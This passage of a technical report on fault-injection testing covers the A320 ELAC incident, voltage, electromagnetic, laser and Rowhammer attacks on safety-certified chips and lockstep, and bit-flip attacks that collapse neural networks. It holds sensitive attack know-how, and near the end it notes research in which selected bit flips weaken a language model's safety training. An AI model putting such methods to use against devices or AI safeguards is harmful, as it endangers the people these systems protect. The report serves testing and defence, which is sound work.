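Some experimental evidence supports this reply. Given-Wilson, Jafri and Legay, in *Combined Software and Hardware Fault Injection Vulnerability Detection*, compared simulated faults with electromagnetic pulses on a real chip. Their main test program checked a value that was always correct, so it should always have returned the same number. The attack aimed to make it return the number reserved for an incorrect value. In simulation, they altered the program's machine code in various ways and checked which changes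 produced that number. They then tried to produce it with pulses on the chip.

Many of the weaknesses that Given-Wilson and colleagues found in simulation did not appear in their hardware experiments. The effects of the pulses did not match any single fault model, and the researchers concluded that a pulse has no consistent or exact effect on the chip. An attacker with this equipment would have a modest M for many of the simulated faults, because the attacker could not produce them reliably.

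The same experiments also show how simulation can improve aim. For the fault models used, the simulation found every weakness that the pulses revealed. It could therefore identify the most promising places in the program, which cut the number of hardware experiments needed to demonstrate a weakness from tens or hundreds of thousands to 210. Given-Wilson and colleagues present this as a method for testers, but an attacker with a copy of the program could narrow the search in the same way. The researchers also mention more precise equipment, such as lasers that can target specific transistors.

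M therefore depends on the particular attacker and their equipment and knowledge, and it can grow during an attack. An attacker who learns from each attempt may start close to M = 1 and end far above it. They may buy a copy of the device and do most of their learning on it, where it does not matter if the safety mechanism raises an alarm or the device locks itself.

The reply holds if the tested fault space includes every fault the attacker can cause, M has a defensible upper limit that still applies after the attacker has practised, and the number of attempts is limited. The product of M, the number of attempts and P(F) must also be well below 1. Suppose an attacker with M = 1,000 gets 100 attempts before the device locks permanently. To keep their overall chance of success below 1%, P(F) must be at most 1 in 10 million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30 million random injections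 without a failure.

A tester who can describe this attacker well enough to justify M = 1,000 can use fewer injections by drawing them from Q instead of P. The chance of success per attempt must then be at most 1 in 10,000, which about 30,000 injections without a failure are enough to show. The software that C V and colleagues present can work this way. It draws the places and times of the faults at random, but only within a part of the circuit and a period that the tester selects as an attacker's likely target. The result is still an average over that selection, so it gives no assurance about an attacker who can aim more precisely or who aims elsewhere.

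Researchers have measured the gap between the effects of random and selected faults in experiments on safety-certified chips and on neural networks, where a few selected bit flips can do far more damage than many random ones.

### Targeted tests for safety alone: the A320 recall

A tester can also search for the worst fault without an attacker in mind. A random campaign may miss a rare but dangerous combination of conditions that a large fleet in daily use may eventually encounter. Semiconductor Engineering's *Airbus A320 Recall* makes this case with an incident from late 2025. Its authors work on fault-injection testing, so they have an interest in the conclusion, and the official documents support only part of their account.

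On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to preliminary text from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced by the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025). The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The event probably happened during a switchover between the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), two units that help control its pitch and roll, according to the same notice.

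On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to replace the software in certain ELACs before the next flight. Its alert to operators, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), attributes the problem to a vulnerability of one hardware type running software version L104 "in case of exposure to solar flares". In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have the vulnerability, so the remedy was to reinstall the previous one, which took about three hours of work per aircraft.

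Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that the fix might affect about 6,000 jets. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft it covered might need the change. The title of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update designed to protect against in-flight loss* describes L104, the update linked to the grounding, as meant to prevent loss of control.

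Regulators have been more cautious about the cause than Airbus. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European regulator's emergency order in July 2026, calls an ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The NTSB's preliminary text is similarly tentative in referring to a concern with the design of the ELAC software.

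Semiconductor Engineering, by contrast, states as fact that solar radiation corrupted flight-control data. It also claims that investigators traced the problem to a specific combination of inputs that the new software failed to handle, and infers that the test strategy had gaps. The alert, the directives and the NTSB text contain no such finding, and none describes how L104 was tested. The incident therefore can't show that random testing missed the problem or that targeted testing would have found it.

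The article's more general argument is that a solar storm makes safety resemble security, because faults become frequent and several may strike at once. A calculation for the voter partly supports this. If a storm raises p, the probability that a channel is wrong, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², the probability that at least two of three channels are wrong rises by a factor of about 10,000, to 3 × 10⁻⁴. If such storms take up 1% of operating time, they account for nearly all of the system's failures. Averaging p over the whole year and then assuming independence underestimates the failure rate by a factor of about 25.

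A storm increases the number of faults, and with it the chance of combinations, but it does not direct them at particular weaknesses, so M stays close to 1. A random campaign can cover this if the tester includes storm conditions in P and injects several faults per run. The reason for targeted testing is that some dangerous faults make up such a small share of the fault space that random draws are unlikely to find them.

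In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) suggests how a software update could introduce faults like these. Daniels, who co-wrote the main standard for aviation software, explains that error-correcting memory does not protect values while they are inside the processor. Aircraft designers therefore rely mainly on redundant channels, with protection in the software as a further layer. He worked on the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, which kept three copies of all critical data so that it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. He suspects that L104 added functions that no other channel checked, and that the software did not protect their data well enough, but he says that anyone outside the investigation can only guess.

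If his guess is right, a tester could list the new values that no other channel checks and corrupt each one at the worst moment. As an invented example, suppose a computer has one megabyte of memory, 3,200 of its bits hold such values, and flipping one of those bits is dangerous only during 1% of flight time, for instance while one computer hands over to another. About four in a million random flips would be dangerous, so a campaign of 9,604 random injections would have a 96% chance of missing the problem. A tester who forces the handover and flips each of the 3,200 bits in turn would find it in at most 3,200 runs.

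To judge how much the discovery matters for safety, the tester would have to return to the natural distribution of faults. If a bit in this memory flips once in 1,000 flight hours, dangerous flips occur about four times in a billion hours, which exceeds aviation regulators' limit of roughly one in a billion for catastrophic failures. If a bit flips only once in a million hours, the rate of dangerous flips is well within the limit, and the weakness would matter mainly to someone who could cause the flip on purpose.

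## How are deliberate faults injected, and what did they do to safety-certified chips?

A chip computes correctly only while its supply voltage, clock and surroundings stay within the limits its designers assumed. To inject a fault physically, an attacker pushes the chip outside those limits for a tiny fraction of a second. The chip is usually unharmed, so the attacker can try again. According to *Glitch in the Sky* (2026), a paper on voltage attacks against drone flight controllers, common results are flipped bits in memory, corrupted data in the processor's registers and skipped instructions.

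A fault that makes the processor skip an instruction can matter more than one that produces a wrong number. Many programs make a decision with a single jump instruction, which might, for instance, send the program to "access denied" after a wrong password. If the processor skips the jump, the program may carry on as though the password had been right. *Glitch in the Sky* points out that such faults can bypass safety routines as well as security checks.

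### What each method can reach

Lowering the supply voltage makes transistors switch more slowly. Signals in a chip must pass through many transistors and settle before the next clock tick. During a voltage dip, some arrive too late, so the chip stores an old or incomplete value. If the dip coincides with a memory read, the processor may receive wrong data. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really* calls lowering the voltage the cheapest method, because it requires only a power source and some wires. An attacker can time the dip precisely but has little control over where it acts, since it affects everything on the same supply line.

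Disturbing the clock has a similar effect. The attacker makes one tick arrive early, before the signals have settled. This lets the attacker choose exactly which cycle to disturb, but it works only on chips that use an external clock.

In an electromagnetic attack, a small coil above the chip produces a short magnetic pulse that induces currents in the chip's wiring. The pulse mainly affects the area under the coil, so the result depends on where the coil is placed. *EMMap* (2025) proposes a systematic way to map this dependence and classify the resulting faults, with pilot experiments on three microcontrollers (small computers on a single chip).

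A laser gives the most control over where the fault occurs. Its light releases electric charge in the silicon and can switch a small group of transistors. A cosmic particle does much the same, and engineers who test chips for use in space also use lasers to imitate radiation. The attacker has to open the chip's package to let the light in.

| Method | Control over place | Control over time | Access required |
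|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage disturbance | Low: everything on one supply line | High | Contact with the power supply |
| Clock disturbance | Low: everything on one clock | Very high | An external clock signal |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Medium: the area under the coil | High | Close to the chip |
| Laser | Very high: a few transistors | High | An opened chip |
| Rowhammer (repeated memory access) | Medium: weak cells next to rows the attacker can use | Low | Only the ability to run a program |

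Equipment costs keep few attackers out. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to threat analysis for vehicle electronics, puts them at tens of US dollars for voltage disturbance and a few hundred for electromagnetic pulses. It is harder to find a moment and strength that work reliably. Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) describe this search in *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* as the most complex part of every voltage experiment.

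An attacker can sometimes inject faults without touching the device, because some processors let software adjust their voltage and frequency to save power. In *Plundervolt* (2020), Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used this feature to corrupt calculations inside a protected area of Intel processors. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* notes that researchers have mostly shown such effects on platforms other than automotive microcontrollers.

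### Two chips with the highest safety rating

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements for vehicles from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level. Microcontrollers for ASIL D systems usually rely on lockstep, which compares the outputs of paired processor cores.

Designers have also accounted for a single disturbance that hits both cores. Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues (2023) explain in *SafeLS* that one core runs slightly behind the other, so the two are never in the same state. A disturbance that strikes both at once should therefore cause different errors, which the comparison can detect. *SafeLS* describes this delay as protection against random hardware errors, such as those from radiation and other electromagnetic interference.

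In the abstract of a 2017 conference talk, Pareja and Wiersma reported that lockstep had not prevented fault injection on the chips they analysed, which came from several manufacturers. They described the belief that lockstep stops such attacks as common, although the ASIL D requirements do not cover security. The belief seems reasonable because an attacker's pulse is also electromagnetic interference.

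In *Safety ≠ Security* (2017), Wiersma and Pareja examined two microcontrollers rated ASIL D. They used one set-up to study how the chips respond to faults, and a more realistic one to attack the debugging interfaces. Engineers use these interfaces to read and change a chip's memory during development. Manufacturers lock them before the product goes on sale, because anyone with access could copy the software and secret keys.

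Wiersma and Pareja concluded that the safety mechanisms did not protect adequately against fault injection and that the chips needed additional countermeasures. Each set-up took about a week to prepare. Once an attacker has found the right settings, they can repeat the attack in less than an hour. The attacker needs physical access to a chip, but Wiersma and Pareja argue that this doesn't justify ignoring the threat, because the stolen software and keys can help prepare a remote attack later. An attack on one chip could therefore lead to remote attacks on many cars.

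*BAM BAM!! On Reliability of EMFI for in-situ Automotive ECU Attacks* (O'Flynn, 2020), a later paper on the same kind of attack, reports that electromagnetic pulses against ordinary application code in the 2017 study succeeded 18% to 57% of the time. Wiersma and Pareja did not name the chips, but O'Flynn infers from the description of the protection mechanism that one belonged to the MPC57xx series. Pozzobon (2023) adds that the attack targeted the system that configures recent PowerPC microcontrollers.

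These success rates are consistent with the safety rating. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of at least 99% for the single-point fault metric. If natural faults defeat a chip's mechanisms 1% of the time and 18% to 57% of an attacker's pulses succeed, then M, the factor by which the attacker's aim beats chance, must be at least 18 to 57. It could be infinite, because a pulse may cause combinations of errors that the safety analysis leaves out. This comparison is only rough, because the two percentages count different things.

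Attacks on application code also succeed more easily than attacks on a finished product. Saß and colleagues distinguish cooperative set-ups, in which the tester can reprogram the chip and make it signal when the targeted code begins, from non-cooperative ones, in which the tester can do neither. High success rates in a cooperative set-up are evidence that the safety mechanisms let faults through, but an outsider would find this harder to exploit than the rates suggest. The attack on the debugging interfaces is therefore more relevant to a car maker, even if each attempt is less likely to succeed.

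O'Flynn analysed the microcontroller of a 2019 automotive control unit under laboratory conditions and then attacked it inside the unit itself. According to Pozzobon, the target was a start-up module found only in older chips of this family. Newer chips keep their start-up code in rewritable memory, which the manufacturer can patch, so the attack does not affect them.

### What lockstep leaves uncovered

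If a pulse changes an input on its way from a shared memory or over a shared connection, both cores process the same wrong value and lockstep finds no difference. Error-correcting memory protects stored values, but a value can still change undetected after it leaves the memory unless the connection has its own check.

Other decisions may not involve the cores at all. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* points out that a fault can reverse the decision to block readout of a chip's memory, or the result of the password check for special start-up modes. If a separate circuit makes the readout decision, a fault there can unlock the memory while both lockstep cores work perfectly.

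A difference between the cores may also go undetected, because the comparison circuit is hardware and can fail too. *SYNFI* (2022) examined this possibility before manufacture in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design that uses lockstep specifically to protect software against injected faults. The paper assumed that an attacker had already changed the address of the next instruction in the main core but not in its partner, then simulated further faults in the circuit that should raise the alarm.

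The alarm worked when there was no second fault. This needed checking because the software that turns a chip design into a circuit removes parts that look superfluous, which can include duplicates. But one additional fault was enough to suppress the alarm, so the attack takes two faults in total, one to redirect the program and one to suppress the alarm. Two such faults are unlikely to coincide at random, and start-up tests make this even less likely by finding broken alarm circuits. But start-up tests don't help against a second fault that lasts a few billionths of a second and arrives together with the first.

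Lockstep comparison may also miss skipped instructions. *An Approach for Building Security Resilience in AUTOSAR Based Safety Critical Systems* cites a study of ASIL D microcontrollers in which voltage disturbances made the processor skip instructions and lockstep did not detect it. This account is second-hand and gives no rate.

### What an alarm is worth when the attacker can try again

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker with time. If the success rate q is 0.34% per attempt, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which passes 50% at 204 attempts and reaches about 97% at 1,000. At one attempt every 3.6 seconds, 1,000 attempts take an hour.

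The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that q stays the same. In practice, attackers spend much of their preparation raising q, as Wiersma and Pareja did in the week they spent on each set-up. Attempts may also not be independent. If a chip completely resists a particular kind of fault, no number of attempts to inject it will succeed, and 1,000 failures with the wrong settings are little evidence of how a chip would respond to the right ones.

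An attacker's chance of success also depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose each attempt has a 0.34% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, and otherwise has no effect. The chance of a success before the first alarm is then 0.0034/(0.0034 + 0.1), or 3.3%.

| Response to an alarm | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Restart the chip each time | About 97% in 1,000 attempts |
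| Lock it permanently after ten alarms | At most 28% |
| Lock it permanently after the first alarm | At most 3.3% |

The detection rate is the same in all three rows. A safety engineer will normally choose the restart, because a random disturbance has usually passed by the time the chip is running again. A restart only delays an attacker. Permanent locking stops the attack but would be dangerous in a brake controller, where a single particle strike could disable the brakes for good.

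Locking also protects less well if the attacker can buy replacements. With a 3.3% chance of success per chip, an attacker willing to ruin 50 chips has an 81% chance of succeeding on at least one. That may be worth the expense if all the chips contain the same software or key.

### Defences designed for one fault at a time

A common defence against skipped instructions is to do important things twice. A program may check a password twice, or a chip may store a security setting in two places and raise an alarm if the copies differ. A single fault then affects only one of the two checks or copies.

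Designers have often treated an attack with several coordinated faults as impractical. If an attacker has 1,000 possible moments to inject each fault, trying every combination for four faults would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion, attempts.

Saß and colleagues showed in 2023 that the search can be much shorter. They attacked four microcontrollers with TrustZone-M, a feature that separates a chip's secure software and data from its ordinary programs. All four check memory access in several interdependent places, and the two made by NXP also have protection against fault injection, including duplicate security settings. The researchers aimed to read secrets from the secure memory.

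Saß and colleagues looked for each fault separately instead of trying combinations. They used signs that one of the intended faults had hit even though the attack had failed. If each search takes 1,000 attempts, four searches take 4,000, while trying every combination takes a trillion. They still had to adjust the combination at the end, because each fault can disturb the timing of the next. Their method was 50 times as fast as conventional search for two faults and about 8 times as fast for four. These gains are far smaller than the simple count suggests, but they cut the average time for four consecutive faults to about a day.

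The attack defeated all the fault-injection protections on the NXP chips, and a subset of the same faults defeated the other two chips. None of the four is an automotive safety microcontroller, so the experiment doesn't provide direct evidence about the chips in Wiersma and Pareja's study. However, it undermines the argument, used by both safety and security engineers, that multiple faults in one run are too improbable to test. Schirmeier and colleagues calculated that two independent flips in memory during the same run are so improbable that a random campaign can leave them out. But an attacker's faults are not independent, because the same person times all of them.

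Saß and colleagues reported their findings to NXP and proposed a software defence that would stop an attacker from searching for the faults one by one. Under this approach, the strength of duplication depends on both the number of copies and what an attacker can learn from a partial success. A test that injects only one fault at a time does not measure either factor.

### Security equipment in a safety investigation

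Safety engineers used electromagnetic interference to inject faults long before attackers bought cheap pulse generators. Arlat and colleagues compared it with other methods on the MARS system. Newer security equipment gives finer control over the pulse, and O'Flynn has used such equipment to investigate a safety problem.

In a January 2021 article, *Finding a $Billion Dollar Fault Mode*, O'Flynn tried to track down a fault in a car's engine control unit that opened the throttle without anyone pressing the pedal. Electromagnetic pulses appeared to produce this behaviour on a workbench. He uses the word "bug" loosely, because the trigger was corrupted data. *EMFI-Triggered Software Faults* (O'Flynn, 2025) describes how he then repeated the tests on a running car.

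In this scenario, the pulse generator stands in for accidental causes of data corruption, not for an attacker, and it makes a very rare event frequent enough to study. If the throttle opens, the engineer knows that some corrupted state can get past the safety mechanisms, but not how often that state arises on the road. The pulse may also change many values at once, so finding the critical one takes further work.

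### Injecting attacks, vulnerabilities and intrusions

The most direct way to inject a deliberate fault into software is to attack it. A successful attack requires a vulnerability in the target, so a tester can also insert the vulnerability, or the result of a successful attack, by hand.

This division goes back to MAFTIA, a European research project of the early 2000s on systems that tolerate both accidents and attacks. In its model, an intrusion is a fault that arises when an attack exploits a vulnerability. As with other faults, it leads to an error, and the error leads to a failure. A system can interrupt this chain by repairing vulnerabilities, blocking attacks or tolerating the intrusion.

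In attack injection, the tester sends hostile inputs to the target and watches how it reacts. Antunes, Neves and colleagues did this in *Vulnerability Discovery with Attack Injection* (2010), using a tool that generates many attacks from a description of a communication protocol. They tested 16 publicly available email servers and found vulnerabilities even in well-known ones. If such a campaign finds nothing, the safety mechanisms behind the vulnerable part remain untested because no attack reached them.

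Vulnerability injection gets around this by first adding a weakness to the program. In *Vulnerability & Attack Injection for Web Applications* (2009), Fonseca, Vieira and Madeira inserted realistic programming mistakes into websites, then attacked them automatically to test tools meant to detect such attacks. This method gives realistic results only if the inserted mistakes resemble those that programmers actually make.

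In intrusion injection, the tester puts the system directly into the state that a successful attacker would create. Gonçalves, Antunes and Vieira developed this method in *Intrusion Injection for Virtualized Systems* (2023) for hypervisors, the programs that isolate virtual computers sharing one machine. They reproduced the corrupted states that known attacks cause in Xen, a widely used hypervisor, including in versions where developers had already fixed the vulnerabilities. A tester can therefore study the consequences of an attack without knowing how to carry it out.

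A forged "I am alive" message can defeat a watchdog, and a tester can try to produce one in three ways. In an attack injection, the tester sends hostile network traffic to the machine and may never get in. In a vulnerability injection, the tester removes a check from the program's code and then breaks in through the gap. In an intrusion injection, the tester takes control of the machine directly and forges the message. Only intrusion injection is certain to test the watchdog against forgery.

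Intrusion injection tests whether a mechanism holds once an attacker is already inside. It does not measure how hard it is to get inside, just as a coverage figure does not measure how often particles strike.

### Flipping bits by reading memory

Rowhammer uses ordinary software to cause physical faults. A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge, which leaks away unless the memory refreshes it many times a second. The cells that hold these charges lie in rows, and every access to a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program accesses the same rows often enough between two refreshes, some nearby cells lose their charge and their bits flip.

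In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues caused such flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Only some cells are weak enough to flip, so an attacker can't target every bit. But the same cells tend to flip again, so the attacker can look for them first and then arrange for valuable data to be stored there.

Error-correcting memory, which seemed a natural defence, commonly uses codes that can correct or detect up to two flipped bits in a word. Three flips can turn one valid word into another, which then passes the check. Accidents almost never cause three flips in the same word. If each of the 72 bits in a protected word flipped independently with a probability of one in a billion before the next correction, the chance of exactly three flips would be about 6 × 10⁻²³.

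Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues tested this defence on servers in *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (2019). They found that a read takes measurably longer when the memory controller has to correct an error. An attacker can use this delay to find weak cells one at a time, while the code repairs every flip. Once the attacker knows of three suitable cells in the same word, they can flip all three together, and the corrupted word passes the check. Cojocar and colleagues found that error correction reduced the opportunities for attack but did not prevent reliable attacks on vulnerable memory. Their results concern the hardware of the time, but a random campaign would miss this weakness on any system because it wouldn't measure how long corrections take.

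*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) extended Rowhammer to the memory of graphics processors, on which most AI models run. The researchers caused eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000 card. Flipping one well-chosen bit in a stored weight reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from about 80% to below 1%. The card's error correction could have repaired each flip, since each was a single-bit error, but it is off by default. According to the researchers, turning it on slows AI workloads by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory.

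## How far apart are random and deliberate faults in neural networks?

A neural network computes its answers using millions or billions of stored numbers called weights. Slightly changing one weight rarely changes the answer, so engineers long considered networks robust to memory faults. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights take up about 93 million bits.

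Rakin and colleagues tested an image classifier whose weights had been rounded to 8 bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, by less than one percentage point, but flipping 13 selected bits lowered it from 69.5% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. Thirteen is the median of five searches, and three other classifiers needed between 11 and 17 flips. The researchers flipped the bits in software, assuming that an attacker could do the same in memory with Rowhammer.

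### How a search finds 13 bits among 93 million

There are about 6 × 10⁹³ ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million, so nobody can try them all. Rakin and colleagues shortened the search by using the gradient, which shows how fast the network's error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the error, while the attack uses it to estimate which bits would increase the error most.

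The search tests the most promising bit in each layer, keeps the flip that does the most damage and starts again from the damaged network. In a network with about 20 layers, 13 rounds take roughly 260 trial flips. Saß and colleagues similarly shortened the search for several voltage faults by finding them one at a time. The bit-flip search requires a copy of the weights and a few hundred sample images, so its results apply to a well-informed attacker.

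A random campaign would almost certainly miss the 13 bits. The chance that 9,604 random single flips hit any of them is about 9,604 × 13 / 93,500,000, or 0.13%. Even a hit might reveal little, because the damage comes from the flips in combination. If the tester instead flipped 13 random bits in each run, they would hit this exact set about once in 6 × 10⁹³ runs. Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Scaling Factors*, give a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁵, which is somewhat too low, and conclude that such faults are extremely unlikely to happen at random.

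That is true of this particular set, but many other sets may also do damage. On a smaller network, five searches with different sample images needed 7, 10, 10, 12 and 17 flips, so they found at least four different sets. If only one in a trillion sets of 13 bits broke ResNet-18, there would still be about 6 × 10⁸¹ damaging sets, yet a random campaign would practically never find one. For an attacker who can flip 13 chosen bits, M, the factor by which their aim beats chance, can be up to 6 × 10⁹³, so no feasible number of random runs gives a useful bound.

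### When one random flip is enough

Rakin and colleagues found nearly the opposite for the original network, before they rounded its weights. That network stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, a binary form of scientific notation with eight bits for the exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight smaller than 2 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, which turns 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶. A value this large dominates everything the network calculates from it.

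An 8-bit weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a step size that all the weights in the layer share. A single bit flip can change it by at most 128 steps, about the size of the largest weight in the layer. This limit is the main reason 100 random flips did so little harm to the rounded network.

Rakin and colleagues report that one random bit flip was enough to break the floating-point ResNet-18. One passage calls the flip simply random, but another says it was in the top exponent bit of a random weight. If the second description is correct, one in 32 random flips would break the network. A campaign of 9,604 injections would hit about 300 such bits, the first probably within a few dozen runs. An attacker who targeted these bits would succeed only 32 times as often as random flips, so for this network the random campaign and the attack would expose the same weakness.

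In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) compared number formats using a physical fault. They loaded sections of four classifiers' weights into a memory chip, hit the chip with one electromagnetic pulse and ran the networks with the corrupted weights on a separate graphics card. The accuracy of almost all the floating-point versions dropped to the level of guessing.

The paper's abstract reports accuracy of around 70% for the 8-bit version of one classifier, VGG-11, but this holds only for damage to the middle layers. When the pulse corrupted the first section of weights, accuracy fell to 0.15%. The 8-bit ResNet-18 kept at most 6.4% accuracy, whichever section was hit. In a preliminary scan, one pulse at the most sensitive spot corrupted about 15% of the bytes on the chip. Tolerating 100 scattered bit flips is no evidence that a network will tolerate a fault this large, even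 when nobody chose the bits.

### Random flips in a selected region

An attacker may not need to choose individual bits. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, studied the few numbers that a rounded network still stores at high precision, including biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. Designers don't round these numbers because doing so would reduce accuracy and save hardly any memory.

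The researchers tested six image and speech classifiers and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. They first flipped up to 64 bits chosen at random from all the stored bits. The median accuracy of five classifiers hardly changed, and the language models fell to chance level in at most 12.5% of runs. The sixth classifier, which keeps an unusually large share of its bits at high precision, fell to chance level in 33.4% of runs.

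Abumandour and colleagues then drew the bit flips at random from the high-precision numbers only. Each of the ten models fell to chance level in at least 81.5% of runs, and the median successful run took 24 flips or fewer on every model. The attacker knows the network's structure but not its weights, and has no test data. They also carried out the attack on a real computer, where the median attack again reduced all four language models to chance level.

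High-precision numbers make up 0.2% to 9.7% of the classifiers' bits, so restricting a bit flip to them gives an M of about 10 to 500. In the language models they make up less than 0.04%, so M is above 2,500. If one run has several flips, their factors multiply. An attacker who knows only the network's structure can therefore undermine a bound from a random fault-injection campaign.

However, flips in high-precision numbers do not explain all the damage to the language models. If these numbers hold less than 0.04% of the bits, 64 random flips will hit one in at most about 2.5% of runs. In the model that fell to chance level in 12.5% of runs, most of the collapses must have come from flips in other bits. Random fault injection would find this weakness without an attacker's knowledge.

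Abumandour and colleagues also tested two safety mechanisms. One clips each layer's results to the range seen in normal operation, an approach that Esposito and colleagues had examined for hardware faults. This clipping did not change the attack's success rate on any of the six classifiers, because 8-bit arithmetic already clips the results to nearly the same range.

The other mechanism, DeepDyve, runs a smaller checker network alongside the main one and repeats the main calculation when their answers differ. After 20 bit flips in each network, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs. The repeated calculations were still wrong, because the flipped bits stay in memory until someone reloads the weights.

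### What weight-level simulation leaves out

A chip that runs a neural network holds program instructions, settings and intermediate results as well as weights, and a physical fault can corrupt any of them. In a second study, *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) aimed single electromagnetic pulses at a USB device that runs image classifiers. They point out that simulated bit flips in weights and intermediate results can't reproduce a fault that sends the program to the wrong instruction or corrupts data in transit.

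They ran about 16,000 trials to find sensitive spots, then tested one spot with 1,536 pulses divided among three classifiers. Depending on the classifier and the timing, 18% to 31% of the pulses reduced accuracy to below 5%, and it stayed there until the researchers reloaded the network. Another 12% to 40% made the device hang or disconnect until they switched it off and on again. Esposito and colleagues saw no crashes or hangs when they simulated faults in the weights.

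A watchdog can catch the hangs but not the collapse in accuracy, because the device keeps returning answers. Checking the weights when the device loads them is not enough either, because pulses that struck the idle device after loading caused collapses about as often as pulses during a calculation. Kučerák and colleagues recommend classifying a known picture at regular intervals and reloading the network if the answer changes. This would catch most severe collapses, but it could easily miss a fault that affects only a few kinds of picture.

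The experiments also roughly measure how much aim matters. When the researchers placed the coil at 2,750 random points and fired before the calculation began, only three pulses (0.11%) caused a lasting collapse. At the selected spot, with the same timing, the rate was 18% to 29%, roughly 170 to 270 times as high. Because the random scan produced only three collapses, this ratio could be off by a factor of three or more. Random coil positions also don't model natural disturbances, so the ratio can't replace M in a safety calculation.

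Kučerák and colleagues tested a single device and did not run an equally long series without pulses, which would have shown how often it fails on its own. They also could not tell whether a collapse came from corrupted weights, instructions or settings. The cause matters for protecting the device, because error correction on the weights would not help against a corrupted instruction.

### Training against attack can weaken fault tolerance

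Resilience to attack does not guarantee resilience to random faults either. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network misjudge it. The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds such inputs to the training data. Fasfous and colleagues tested how this training affects a network's tolerance of hardware faults.

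Two classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, ran on a reconfigurable chip with an added circuit that flips bits as numbers enter the multipliers. A failure was any classification that differed from the same network's classification without faults. Adversarial training raised ResNet-20's accuracy on adversarial inputs from 1% to 73%, but it also raised the mean failure rate under hardware faults from 29% to 47% for ResNet-20 and from 22% to 43% for ResNet-56.

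These rates are useful only for comparison, because the circuit corrupted between one in 500 and one in 10 of the affected multipliers' calculations, far more than natural faults would.

The explanation is that adversarial training spreads a network's values over a wider range, so the steps between its 8-bit numbers are larger. In some layers the steps were about seven times as large as in the ordinary network, so flipping the same bit changed the real value about seven times as much. Fasfous and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising large weights more heavily during training. This lowered the mean failure rates to 40% and 36%, still well above those of the ordinary networks, but slightly increased failures from faults in the weights.

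Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) report similar evidence in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then set a growing share of its weights to zero, as certain hardware defects do. The adversarially trained version lost accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary one, and the difference was clear once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. Pruning, which removes the smallest weights to save memory, did not clearly make the network more fragile.

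Dangarikar and Merkel repeated each test only five times, and at some fault rates the standard deviation exceeded 30 percentage points, so they claim only the direction of the effect, not its precise size. Larger steps can't be the cause here, because setting a weight to zero never makes it larger. The researchers suspect that adversarial training leaves the boundaries between categories where they are easier to disturb, but they have not shown this.

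Both studies used small networks, so the size of the effect in larger ones is unknown. But a developer who retrains a network to resist attack should not assume that the results of an earlier random fault-injection campaign still hold. The retraining could improve resistance to manipulated inputs, which Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers, while reducing the resilience to faults that Article 15(4) requires.

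### Random faults in language models and agents

Users will probably notice if a classifier is only guessing, so an attacker may prefer a model that still works but behaves differently. Research that Abumandour and colleagues cite indicates that selected bit flips can weaken a language model's safety training, so that it complies with requests it would normally refuse.

Random faults can also change a model's behaviour in ways that matter for security. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) examines agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools and reading the results. Earlier studies of random faults in language models mostly examined only the text the model produced. An agent can notice that an action failed and try again, but it can also act on a wrong answer.

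The researchers ran 218 tasks a total of 6,814 times, with a fault in more than 4,300 of those runs. In each faulty run, they picked one weight at random, flipped two of its bits and left them flipped until the run ended. They injected no faults into the tools or the rest of the software.

They chose two bit flips because error-correcting memory repairs a single flip. But common error-correcting codes still detect two flips, so this fault would normally raise an alarm. The results apply best where error correction is switched off or does not cover the fault's location.

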